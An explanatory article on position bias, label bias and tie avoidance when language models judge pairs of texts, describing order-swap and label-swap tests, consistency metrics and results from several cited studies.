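# Position bias and tie avoidance when language models choose between two texts, and the effect of an answer prefix

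## Asking a language model which of two texts is better

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing what is likely to come next. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also widely used these models to evaluate writing, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two texts, usually two answers to the same question. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), distinguishes this from pointwise judging, where the model scores each text alone, and listwise judging, where it ranks a whole set at once. Pairwise judging is useful when texts differ in ways that are hard to express as a score.

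Researchers use language models as judges mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in five weeks. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, which measure word overlap with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions.

A language model's verdict is useful only if it depends on the texts, and it often depends on other things too. Swapping the order of the two texts can change the verdict, and a model can favor a particular answer letter. Many models also pick a winner between equally good texts, even when the prompt allows a tie.

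Here, a "judge" is a model together with its prompt, its settings and the parser, the code that extracts a verdict from the reply. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge in much the same way and say that changing any component makes a new judge.

### A sample prompt

The prompt below is complete. Its two answers are adapted from an illustration by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Juding the Judges*.

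```
Read the question and the two answers, then decide which
answer is better.

Question: What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?

Option A: 5050

Option B: The numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), so the sum is 50 x 101 = 5050.

Option C: The two answers are equally good.

I will choose Option
```

Each answer has a slot and a label. The slot is the place, first or second, in which the judge sees the text. The label is the letter, number or word that stands for an answer. Labels are usually letters. For example, a leaderboard prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses "m" and "M" for the two texts and "D" for a tie.

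Option C is the tie option. Without it, the prompt would be a forced choice, and the judge would have to pick one of the two texts. The unfinished last line is an answer prefix, which the judge's answer must continue.

The right verdict here is debatable. Both answers are correct, so C is reasonable if only correctness counts, but a reader who wants to see the working would pick B. The prompt doesn't specify what makes an answer "better", so the model has to choose the criterion.

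### How the model arrives at a letter

Before the model processes the prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands or more. For the position after the last token of the prompt, it computes one number for every token in that vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

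```
p(i) = exp(z_i) / ( exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_V) )
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that after the sample prompt the logits are 5 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, and all other logits are too low to matter. Softmax gives A a probability of 72%, B 27% and C about 1%. When the temperature setting is 0, the software picks the most likely token, so the verdict is A. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. To write a longer reply, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

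Each of these probabilities depends on all the preceding text, including the content of the two answers, their order, the letters attached to them and the closing words of the prompt. In the example, adding 1 to the logit of B brings A and B level at 49.5% each, whether the increase comes from a good argument in the second answer or from its position. An increase of that size would be harmless if the content put the two logits 5 apart, but it could decide the verdict if the content put them only 0.5 apart.

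The answer prefix works through the same conditioning. After "I will choose Option", a label is by far the most likely next token. Without those words, the model might begin "Both answers are correct" and reach its verdict several sentences later. Some judges never write a reply. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) asked for a single letter and used software to read the model's next token for A, B and C directly.

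### The same pair in both orders

The basic check on a judge is the order swap: it judges the same pair twice, with the two texts exchanging slots. The labels normally stay where they are, so A still means the first text shown. One possible result for the sample pair looks like this:

| | First slot, label A | Second slot, label B | Verdict | Text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | Bare number | Worked sum | B | Worked sum |
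| Swapped order | Worked sum | Bare number | B | Bare number |

The judge answered B in both orders, so the second slot won each time and the preferred text changed, which is a flip. A judge that answered B and then A would have preferred the worked sum twice. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that in a forced choice, a flip occurs exactly when the same slot wins both times; a tie option allows further combinations, such as a tie in one order only.

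A flip shows that the judge made an error, even when nobody knows which text is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that reversing the order cannot change which text is better, so at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A single flip may still be due to chance. In the illustration by Shi and colleagues, the judge gives a different verdict when it receives the same prompt again, so they check repeated runs before attributing a flip to position.

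The judge's explanation does not reliably reveal position bias. In that illustration, the judge first favours the worked sum for its formula and detail, then, after the swap, favours the bare number for being concise. In a real case from 2023, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, in both orders. Each time, it favoured whichever answer came first and wrote that this answer covered a wider range of topics.

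### MT-Bench and the spread of pairwise judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made pairwise judging common. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. The researchers collected answers from six models, then had both language models and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compare them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This was a strong argument for replacing slow human ratings with fast automatic ones.

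The same paper reported position bias, a preference for one position regardless of the text in it. For each opening question, the researchers generated two answers with GPT-3.5 and had three models judge them in both orders. The prompt allowed ties and told the judge not to let the order influence its decision. GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The bias was mostly towards the first position, which GPT-4 favoured on 30.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 50.0% and Claude-v1 on 75.0%.

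All three judges are long obsolete, and the test was deliberately hard, since two answers from one model are often nearly interchangeable. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it chose the same answer in both orders on 98.8% of pairs. That fits a bias that adds a fixed amount to one option's logit, which matters most when the content barely favors either text. To reduce the effect of position bias, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when a text won in both orders.

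Position bias varies widely among newer judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, including frontier models from the spring of 2026, and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. These numbers are not directly comparable to the 2023 percentages, because flips toward the first position and flips toward the second cancel out, so a judge can score near zero and still flip often. Zarei and colleagues made judges choose between closely matched news summaries and found flips on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

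Pairwise verdicts are now used most visibly to rank models, in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Draxler and colleagues ran 87,958 matches among 167 competitors, most of them versions of language models, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reuses the wording of the MT-Bench prompt. Developers also have judges choose among several candidate solutions to one problem. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a "no preference" answer, on the grounds that forcing a choice between two equally correct solutions adds noise.

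Developers also use LLM judges in training. *FairJudge* (2026) lists evaluation and preference-based alignment among the main applications of LLM judges. In preference-based alignment, developers train a model toward the answers that a judge or a person preferred, so a judge's bias toward one slot can enter the training signal. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes countering this by rewarding a judge, during its own training, for giving the same verdict in both orders.

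Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety, but expected that a modified prompt could cover it. RewardBench 2, a more recent collection of answers for testing judges, has a Safety category, which supplied 17 of the 102 items in the main test by Usami and colleagues.

### Three faults behind the same letter

Suppose a judge answers A to the sample prompt. It may have preferred the bare number on its merits, perhaps for brevity. It may also have chosen that answer because it came first or because it was labelled A, or it may have found the answers equally good and picked one anyway.

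Slot and label are easy to confuse because most prompts label the first text A. Label bias, which some papers call token bias, is a preference for a label regardless of what it stands for. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated the effects of slot and label on exam-style questions by shuffling the letters or removing them. Zheng and colleagues used a simpler test for judges, renaming the two assistants in the prompt. For Claude-v1, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first slot fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the share for the second rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of its apparent preference for the first slot was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's share for the first slot fell only from 30.0% to 28.7%, so its bias was mostly toward the slot.

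The separation is not always this clear. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test on multiple-choice questions, but the results varied too widely between models to be conclusive. Replacing the letters with rare symbols also gave inconclusive results.

The remaining fault is tie avoidance, which means naming a winner between equal texts even when a tie is allowed. Usami and colleagues gave three judges pairs of identical, non-blank texts, and all three declared a tie every time. They then tried pairs that were worded differently but met the same checklist of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time, and in 58 of 60 pairs the winner was whichever text was in a particular position. So a judge can declare ties between identical texts and still avoid them when the wording differs.

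A low number of ties is weak evidence of tie avoidance, since most pairs may really differ. The judge used by Draxler and colleagues chose C, the tie option, in only 0.3% of calls, which could reflect tie avoidance, real differences between the texts or both. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a case where few ties were appropriate. Scoring each answer separately, GPT-5 had given equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs that differed in quality according to the reference standard. When asked to compare the answers directly, with a tie allowed, it named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

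Two changes to the prompt help to tell the causes apart. One is the order swap. The other leaves the texts in place and exchanges their labels, so that the first text becomes B and the second becomes A. For a judge that answered A to the original prompt, the pure cases look like this:

| Cause of the original "A" | Verdict after the texts swap slots | Verdict after the labels swap |
|---|---|---|
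| Real preference for the bare number | B | B |
| Preference for the first slot | A | B |
| Preference for the label A | A | A |
| Tie avoidance | A or B | A or B |

Swapping only the order of the texts cannot separate a preference for a slot from a preference for a label, because either one produces the answer A again. If only the labels are exchanged, a slot preference still looks the same as a real preference for one of the texts. Actual judges also combine these preferences in different strengths, so the evidence has to come from many pairs of texts.

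Tie avoidance has no pattern of its own, because a judge that will not declare a tie has to choose on some other basis, which may be the slot, the label or a trivial feature of the wording. Among the 60 checklist-matched pairs, Qwen2.5-14B chose the same slot twice on 32 and the same text twice on 27. Those 27 results look like real preferences, and some may be defensible, since a checklist does not capture everything that makes a text good. Distinguishing tie avoidance from real preference requires pairs known in advance to be equal, because both can lead a judge to choose the same text again after a swap.

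## Measuring position bias by swapping the order

Running the order swap on a whole set of pairs turns it into a measurement. The judge receives each pair in two separate calls, so the first verdict can't influence the second. The tester then translates each verdict from a slot back into a text, since "first" means text X in one order and text Y in the other. Every pair ends in one of five outcomes, and the two with a consistent winner are counted together as C:

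| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | Second slot | X wins both times | C |
| Second slot | First slot | Y wins both times | C |
| Same slot as in the other order | Same slot as in the other order | Flip | B |
| Tie in one order only | Tie in one order only | Partial tie | U |
| Tie | Tie | Tie both times | T |

Zarei and colleagues use these letters and derive several rates from them. N is the number of pairs with a usable verdict in both orders:

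```
N                      =  C + B + U + T
flip rate              =  B / N
total disagreement     =  (B + U) / N
winner coverage        =  C / N
share of tie verdicts  =  (2T + U) / (2N)
```

Suppose a judge compares answers from two systems, X and Y, to 100 questions. It picks the same winner in both orders on 65 pairs (40 for X and 25 for Y), flips on 25, declares a tie in only one order on 6, and declares a tie in both orders on 4. The flip rate is 25%, total disagreement is 31%, and winner coverage is 65%. Ties make up (8 + 6) / 200 = 7% of the verdicts. There are only 100 pairs, so these rates are rough. A 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 18% to 34%.

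In a forced choice, U and T are zero, so the flip rate equals total disagreement. Adding a tie option can lower the flip rate and still raise total disagreement, because flips that become partial ties leave the total unchanged and consistent wins that become partial ties add to it. Zarei and colleagues observed this effect. The flip rate alone can therefore make a judge look more consistent than it is.

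Papers count ties differently when they measure consistency. Shi and colleagues count a tie in both orders as consistent, and they count a tie in one order plus a win for the first slot in the other as a preference for the first slot. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures total disagreement, the share of pairs for which the judge reaches different verdicts about the two texts in the two orders. On 1,120 pairs of answers, that rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that picked at random between the two texts would disagree with itself on half the pairs, and one that could also pick a tie at random would do so on two thirds. Llama 3 8B's rate was above both levels, so chance alone can't explain it.

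Testers should also report how many pairs they dropped because the judge gave no usable verdict. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest consistency of any judge on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, at 0.92. But 96% of its judgments had failed, so the score is based on the small share that succeeded.

### Which slot gains, and by how much

The flip rate doesn't show which slot the judge favours. For that, the tester splits B into pairs where the first slot won twice and pairs where the second slot won twice. Suppose the 25 flips in the example divide into 18 for the first slot and 7 for the second. Leaving out the six partial ties, the results in each order are:

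| | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Lead for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 40 + 18 = 58 | 25 + 7 = 32 | 26 |
| Y shown first | 40 + 7 = 47 | 25 + 18 = 43 | 4 |

The average lead, 15, reflects the judge's preference for X. Being shown first moves that lead by 11 in either direction. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) writes the same idea as two equations, where v is the average verdict for the first slot, q the preference for a text and b the preference for the slot:

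```
v (original order)  =   q + b
v (swapped order)   =  -q + b
```

The position bias, b, is half the sum of the two averages, and q is half their difference. Three judges made the same 500 comparisons, each in both orders. For the judges from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, b was −0.33, a bias toward the second slot. For the Nemotron judge, it was +0.89, a stronger bias toward the first slot.

The same paper also reports tournaments run without a swap, where the candidate earlier in a list always went in the first slot. List order had almost nothing to do with quality, so each of the four candidates should have won about 25% of the time. With Nemotron as the judge, the first candidate on the list won 67.5% of the tournaments. With DeepSeek, the last one won 44.6%.

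### Four judges on news summaries

Zarei and colleagues applied the swap to 200 science articles that *The Guardian* published between July and October 2025. Four language models summarized each article, which gave six pairs per article and 1,200 pairs in total. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. The researchers therefore had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%.

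Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders, with no tie on offer. The researchers also varied the layout of the prompt, placing the article either before the two summaries or after them. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the same slot won twice:

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
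|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

Adding the figures for the two slots gives the flip rate for each layout, which ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1, article first). The contests were close, which makes flips more likely.

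In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first, had a gap of only one percentage point. The labels A and B stayed with the first and second slots in both layouts, so a fixed preference for one letter can't explain why three of the four judges favoured a different slot when the layout changed.

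DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured either the first or the last text depending on where the article was placed, so it is misleading to describe a judge as simply favouring one or the other. The bias also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues found that o1-mini favoured the first slot on coding, extraction and math questions but was nearly even-handed on reasoning, role play and writing. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked almost neutral overall because they favoured the first slot on some tasks and the second on others.

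Some position biases are more stable. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, and *BayesJudge* (2026) found the same bias on a different collection of summaries, SummEval. GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. Even so, it is safest to treat the direction of a measured bias as a property of the judge, prompt layout and task together.

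It is hard to predict which pairs a judge will flip on. Zarei and colleagues found that the texts in flipped pairs were barely more similar in meaning than those in consistent pairs, averaging 0.876 and 0.868 on a standard measure. Nearly all the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers suggest that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality.

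Shi and colleagues found that consistency rose with the gap in quality between two systems, but this is partly a result of how they measured the gap. They estimated it from win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each system. Inconsistent pairs therefore push the win rate toward 50%, which makes the systems look evenly matched even when their real quality differs.

The verdicts that stay the same after the swap seem to form sensible rankings. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries of the same article where the judge had a consistent winner for every pair. Circular results, in which summary 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, made up at most 1.7% of these sets. However, position bias left few sets to check. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first had only 117 out of 800.

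### Telling bias from random variation

To find out how many flips are due to chance, the tester repeats some calls without changing anything.

The comparison is simple for a forced choice. For one pair, let a be the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and c the probability that it picks X when X comes second. If the calls are independent, then:

```
chance of a flip                   =  a(1 - c) + c(1 - a)
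chance that two repeats disagree   =  a(1 - a) + c(1 - c)     (average of the two orders)
difference                         =  (a - c)^2
```

If order has no effect, the judge picks text X equally often in either position, and its choice changes after a swap exactly as often as it changes when the same prompt is repeated. Suppose the judge picks X 90% of the time when X comes first but 10% of the time when X comes second. Its choice then changes in 82% of swaps but in 18% of repeats. The difference of 64 percentage points is due to the order.

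Zarei and colleagues ran identical prompts three times on 50 of their articles, with the summaries before the article. The last column below subtracts the repeat disagreement from the flip rate:

| Judge | Repeats that disagree | Flip rate over three runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% | about 44 to 45 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% | about 27 to 29 points |
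| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% | about 30 to 34 points |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% | about 6 to 11 points |

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's flips came from the order, while random variation could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation. GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b still samples tokens at random while it reasons before giving its verdict. For these two judges, the overall flip rate varied less than the individual verdicts.

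Shi and colleagues had run a similar check on 12 commercial models, using three repeats at temperature 1. Their measure, repetition stability, is the share of repeats that give the most common answer, averaged over all prompts. Most judges scored above 0.85, and the best above 0.95, so the researchers concluded that position bias in capable judges is not due to mere chance.

These scores understate how often repeated answers disagree. With three repeats, one answer that differs from the other two lowers a prompt's score only to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 0.96 on MT-Bench means that two repeats disagree about 8% of the time. Its verdicts differed between the two orders on 18% of pairs, so order still mattered, but chance may have contributed a good part of that. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MT-Bench, which gave the same answer on every repeat but was consistent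 across orders on only 67% of pairs.

A judge that always picks whichever text comes first would repeat itself perfectly, so high repeatability is not evidence of fairness. Of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, at 0.992, and was also among the most position-biased.

Newer models can vary more when given the same input repeatedly. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested models that sort texts into ordered categories, a different task from pairwise judging. Position had a significantly larger effect than random variation for all but four models. Those four generated the most hidden reasoning and generally varied more between repeats. Similarly, in Zarei and colleagues' data, the two reasoning judges had the least stable verdicts.

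### Separating the slot from the label

An ordinary order swap can't tell a preference for the slot from a preference for the letter. To separate them, the tester changes order and letters independently, which takes four prompts per pair:

| Prompt | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B |
| 2 | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B |
| 3 | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A |
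| 4 | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A |

Across the four prompts, each text appears twice in each slot and twice with each letter. The judge favours the first slot if that slot wins more than half of the decided verdicts, and it favours the letter A if A wins more than half. Prompts 1 and 2 alone are the ordinary swap, where the first slot's share of wins is always identical to A's.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, tested these four combinations with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They asked the model whether short extracts from movie reviews were positive or negative, rather than asking it to compare two texts. The dataset had 10,000 extracts, half of each kind. The prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is: (", so that a letter would come next.

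With the choices "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", the model got 100% of the positive reviews right but only 15% of the negative ones. It was answering B almost regardless of the review. The researchers considered two explanations: the model might prefer positive answers, or it might prefer the option it had read last. They changed the choices to find out:

| Choices in order | Answer the model favoured | Explanation it contradicts |
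|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | B, Positive | |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | B, Negative | Preference for positive answers |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | B, Positive | Preference for the last option |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | B, Negative | Both |

The four results had only the letter B in common. The model was less confident when B came before A, perhaps because that order is unusual.

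Finally, the researchers replaced the letters A and B with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Accuracy was now 75% on positive reviews and 96% on negative ones, and the average of the two rose from 57.5% to 85.5%. The new labels may not explain the whole gain, because this prompt also moved "Positive" to the first slot, and P and N are the initials of the answers. Some imbalance remained, now in favour of "Negative".

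*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* also found evidence that labels cause bias, this time on exam questions. The researchers measured how much a model's performance varied with the letter that marked the correct answer. Shuffling the letters keeps a preference for a slot from showing up as a preference for a letter. Removing the letters and having the model give the answer itself means that only a preference for a slot can remain. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the variation was 5.5 with the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so the letters caused most of it.

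Results for the other 19 models were less uniform. Removing the letters reduced the bias in most cases, but a clear slot preference remained in some models, such as Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. In two Llama 2 models, the bias rose slightly on two of the three test sets, which suggests that the letter and slot preferences had partly cancelled each other out. The paper's remedy, PriDe, corrects for both preferences without distinguishing between them.

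A full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, can measure position bias and label bias at once. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of two sets was more similar to the third. They varied the order, the labels, the type of label, the wording of the question and whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer, which made 32 prompts for each of 180 groups of sets. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. When the third set was labeled A and the options B and C, it chose B 74% of the time. This rose to 92% when B came first and the question was which set was closer.

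Replacing the letter labels with symbols nearly eliminated GPT-4's label preference but increased its position bias. It picked the symbol % over * 54% of the time, and it chose the first option in 73% of cases, up from 54% with letters. In Llama 3.1, symbols didn't reduce either bias. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts brought the rate of choosing one set over the other to 50.0% for GPT-4 and 50.1% for Llama 3.1, about what it should be for sets drawn at random. A balanced design makes this result likely even if the individual answers are poor. The researchers therefore separately tested single words, comparing GPT-4's answers to a rough automatic measure of similarity, and found that taking the majority also improved accuracy.

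Two studies from 2026 found that an option's position mattered more than its label. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four answer options of Ukrainian legal exam questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. How often it chose the last option varied more, from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. Each set of labels still ran in its usual order, though, so this test can't rule out that the model avoids whichever label starts a series.

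Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, changed order and labels separately on pairwise judging tasks. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B after training to give consistent verdicts, so the results describe the bias that remained after training. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the judge kept its verdict on 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but on 45.5% when only the order changed. Changing the order also reduced consistency more on MT-Bench and RewardBench. On PreferenceBench, changing the labels had the larger effect, with 62.8% consistency after a label change and 66.9% after an order change. Since the larger effect can vary by task even for one judge, a tester who needs to know the cause should run all four combinations of order and labels on a sample of the actual task.

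## Testing whether the judge will report a tie

Since an order swap can't distinguish tie avoidance from a real preference, a tester needs a prompt with a tie option and pairs for which a tie is the right verdict. Such pairs come from three sources:

| Test | Why a tie is right | What it means if the judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | The texts are identical | The judge made an error |
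| Different texts of equal quality | Both texts meet the same requirements | The judge made an error by that standard, though the texts may differ in other ways |
| Pairs that people called ties | Human raters didn't pick a winner | The judge disagrees with the raters, who may be wrong |

A judge that declared a tie on every pair would pass all three tests, so the tester also needs pairs in which one text is clearly better.

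### Exact duplicates

The tester puts the same text in both slots and counts how often the judge names a winner. Usami and colleagues call such a verdict "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

The three judges that declared a tie in all 40 of their calls with ordinary duplicates were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. In another 80 calls, 40 with two empty texts and 40 with two texts that contained only whitespace, Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time. Pooling the 120 calls would give it an error rate of 67%, which is misleading because it made no errors on ordinary duplicates. The results for blank texts don't matter for a system that removes blank answers before judging. For any other system, they should be reported separately.

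A clean record on a few dozen duplicates doesn't rule out occasional errors. If a judge makes no errors on n independent pairs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is:

```
upper limit  =  1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

The limit is 7.2% for 40 pairs, 2.9% for 102 and 0.6% for 485. The 40 calls above are weaker evidence than 40 different pairs would be, because the researchers sent each pair twice.

Their main study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, they duplicated an answer that the benchmark marks as better. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged the duplicates with a neutral prompt and with a stricter one. Neither model named a winner on any of the 102 pairs with either prompt. Qwen3.5-35B later named no winner on any of 485 other questions.

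The one exception came when the researchers reran the 102 questions with newer judges. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b named a winner twice, choosing A both times. These two errors put the upper limit on its error rate at 6.0%, just above the 5% the researchers had set as acceptable. It made no errors with the strict prompt.

Unusable replies need a separate count, since they report neither a tie nor a winner. Another model, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks that the parser didn't accept. The researchers published no tie results for that model.

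### Different texts of equal quality

In real comparisons, two equally good answers nearly always differ in wording. The hard part of testing a judge on such pairs is establishing that the answers are equally good without relying on a judge. Usami and colleagues collected 51 pairs of differently worded answers from the "Ties" category of RewardBench 2, but left them out of their results because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers were equivalent.

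Instead, they relied on the 60 checklist-matched pairs, which they built from ten tasks with five requirements each. The texts in a pair differed in length by at most five words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same text won twice | Same slot won twice | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders | Verdicts naming a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
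| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

The last column is the false-preference rate, which is 1 minus the share of tie verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B had a much lower rate than the other two. Most of its false preferences came from pairs where it declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, so a test in a single order would have missed some of them.

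A judge can pass the first test and fail the second because it can recognize duplicates without assessing their quality. To report a tie between different texts, it has to weigh the differences and conclude that they don't matter.

An example with invented logits shows how this could produce opposite verdicts. The judge declares a tie only if C has a higher logit than both A and B. Suppose a preference for the first slot gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 4. If the texts are identical, C's logit might be 8, so the judge declares a tie despite its slot preference. If the texts are equally good but worded differently, C's logit might be only 1, so the judge picks A. Usami and colleagues didn't measure logits, but Llama-3.1-8B's results fit this pattern.

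### Checking that the judge still sees real differences

The ten tasks also supplied pairs of unequal quality. The researchers wrote texts that met only the first requirement, the first two, and so on. When one text met a single extra requirement, Qwen2.5-14B chose it every time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 61% of the time. With a gap of five requirements, all three models always chose the better text. Although Qwen2.5-14B detected every one-requirement difference, it also named a winner almost every time the two texts were equally good.

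The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. Its false-preference rate on the 60 equal pairs fell from 25.8% to zero, but its detection rate for a single extra requirement fell from 94% to 50%, because the model now called many of those pairs ties. If the researchers had tested only equal pairs, the stricter prompt would have looked like a pure improvement. The experiment was small, and they didn't repeat the duplicate test with the strict prompt.

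The main study allowed a better comparison. For each of the 102 questions, the judge also compared the better answer with a worse one of similar length. The neutral prompt told it to declare a tie if the answers were "substantially equivalent in overall quality". The strict prompt reserved a win for "a material quality advantage" and told the judge to treat small differences in style or wording as ties. The table covers both orders, or 204 verdicts per row. A tie counts as a miss:

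| Judge | Prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

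Qwen2.5-32B also gave one unusable reply with the strict prompt. The prompt turned some of this judge's wrong verdicts into ties, but also many of its correct ones. If an unusable reply is as bad as a wrong verdict, the strict prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt produced more ties and more wrong verdicts. The results for the two newer judges barely changed.

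The strict prompt also made Qwen2.5-32B more sensitive to order. Its success rate was 46% in one order and 72% in the other, compared with 87% and 78% under the neutral prompt. The researchers warn that changes in the service during the experiment could have contributed to this difference.

Extra ties and errors can be concentrated in one type of question, which an overall average doesn't show. In the 485-question study, Qwen3.5-35B agreed with the benchmark on 86% of verdicts with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one. On questions about following precise instructions, agreement fell from 59% to 38%.

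### Judges that tie on different programs

Some judges declare ties between different texts. Usami and colleagues tested this with short computer programs. They built 96 items from eight templates. Each item had a correct program, a second correct program written differently, and a faulty one. A separate checker ran the programs on every allowed input and confirmed that the two correct versions always gave the same output.

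The three judges, Qwen3.8-flash-next, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, each declared a tie on all 96 pairs of equivalent programs, in both orders and with both prompts. None of them answered "tie" to everything. When one program was faulty, Qwen3.8-flash-next chose the correct one in at least 95% of verdicts, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time.

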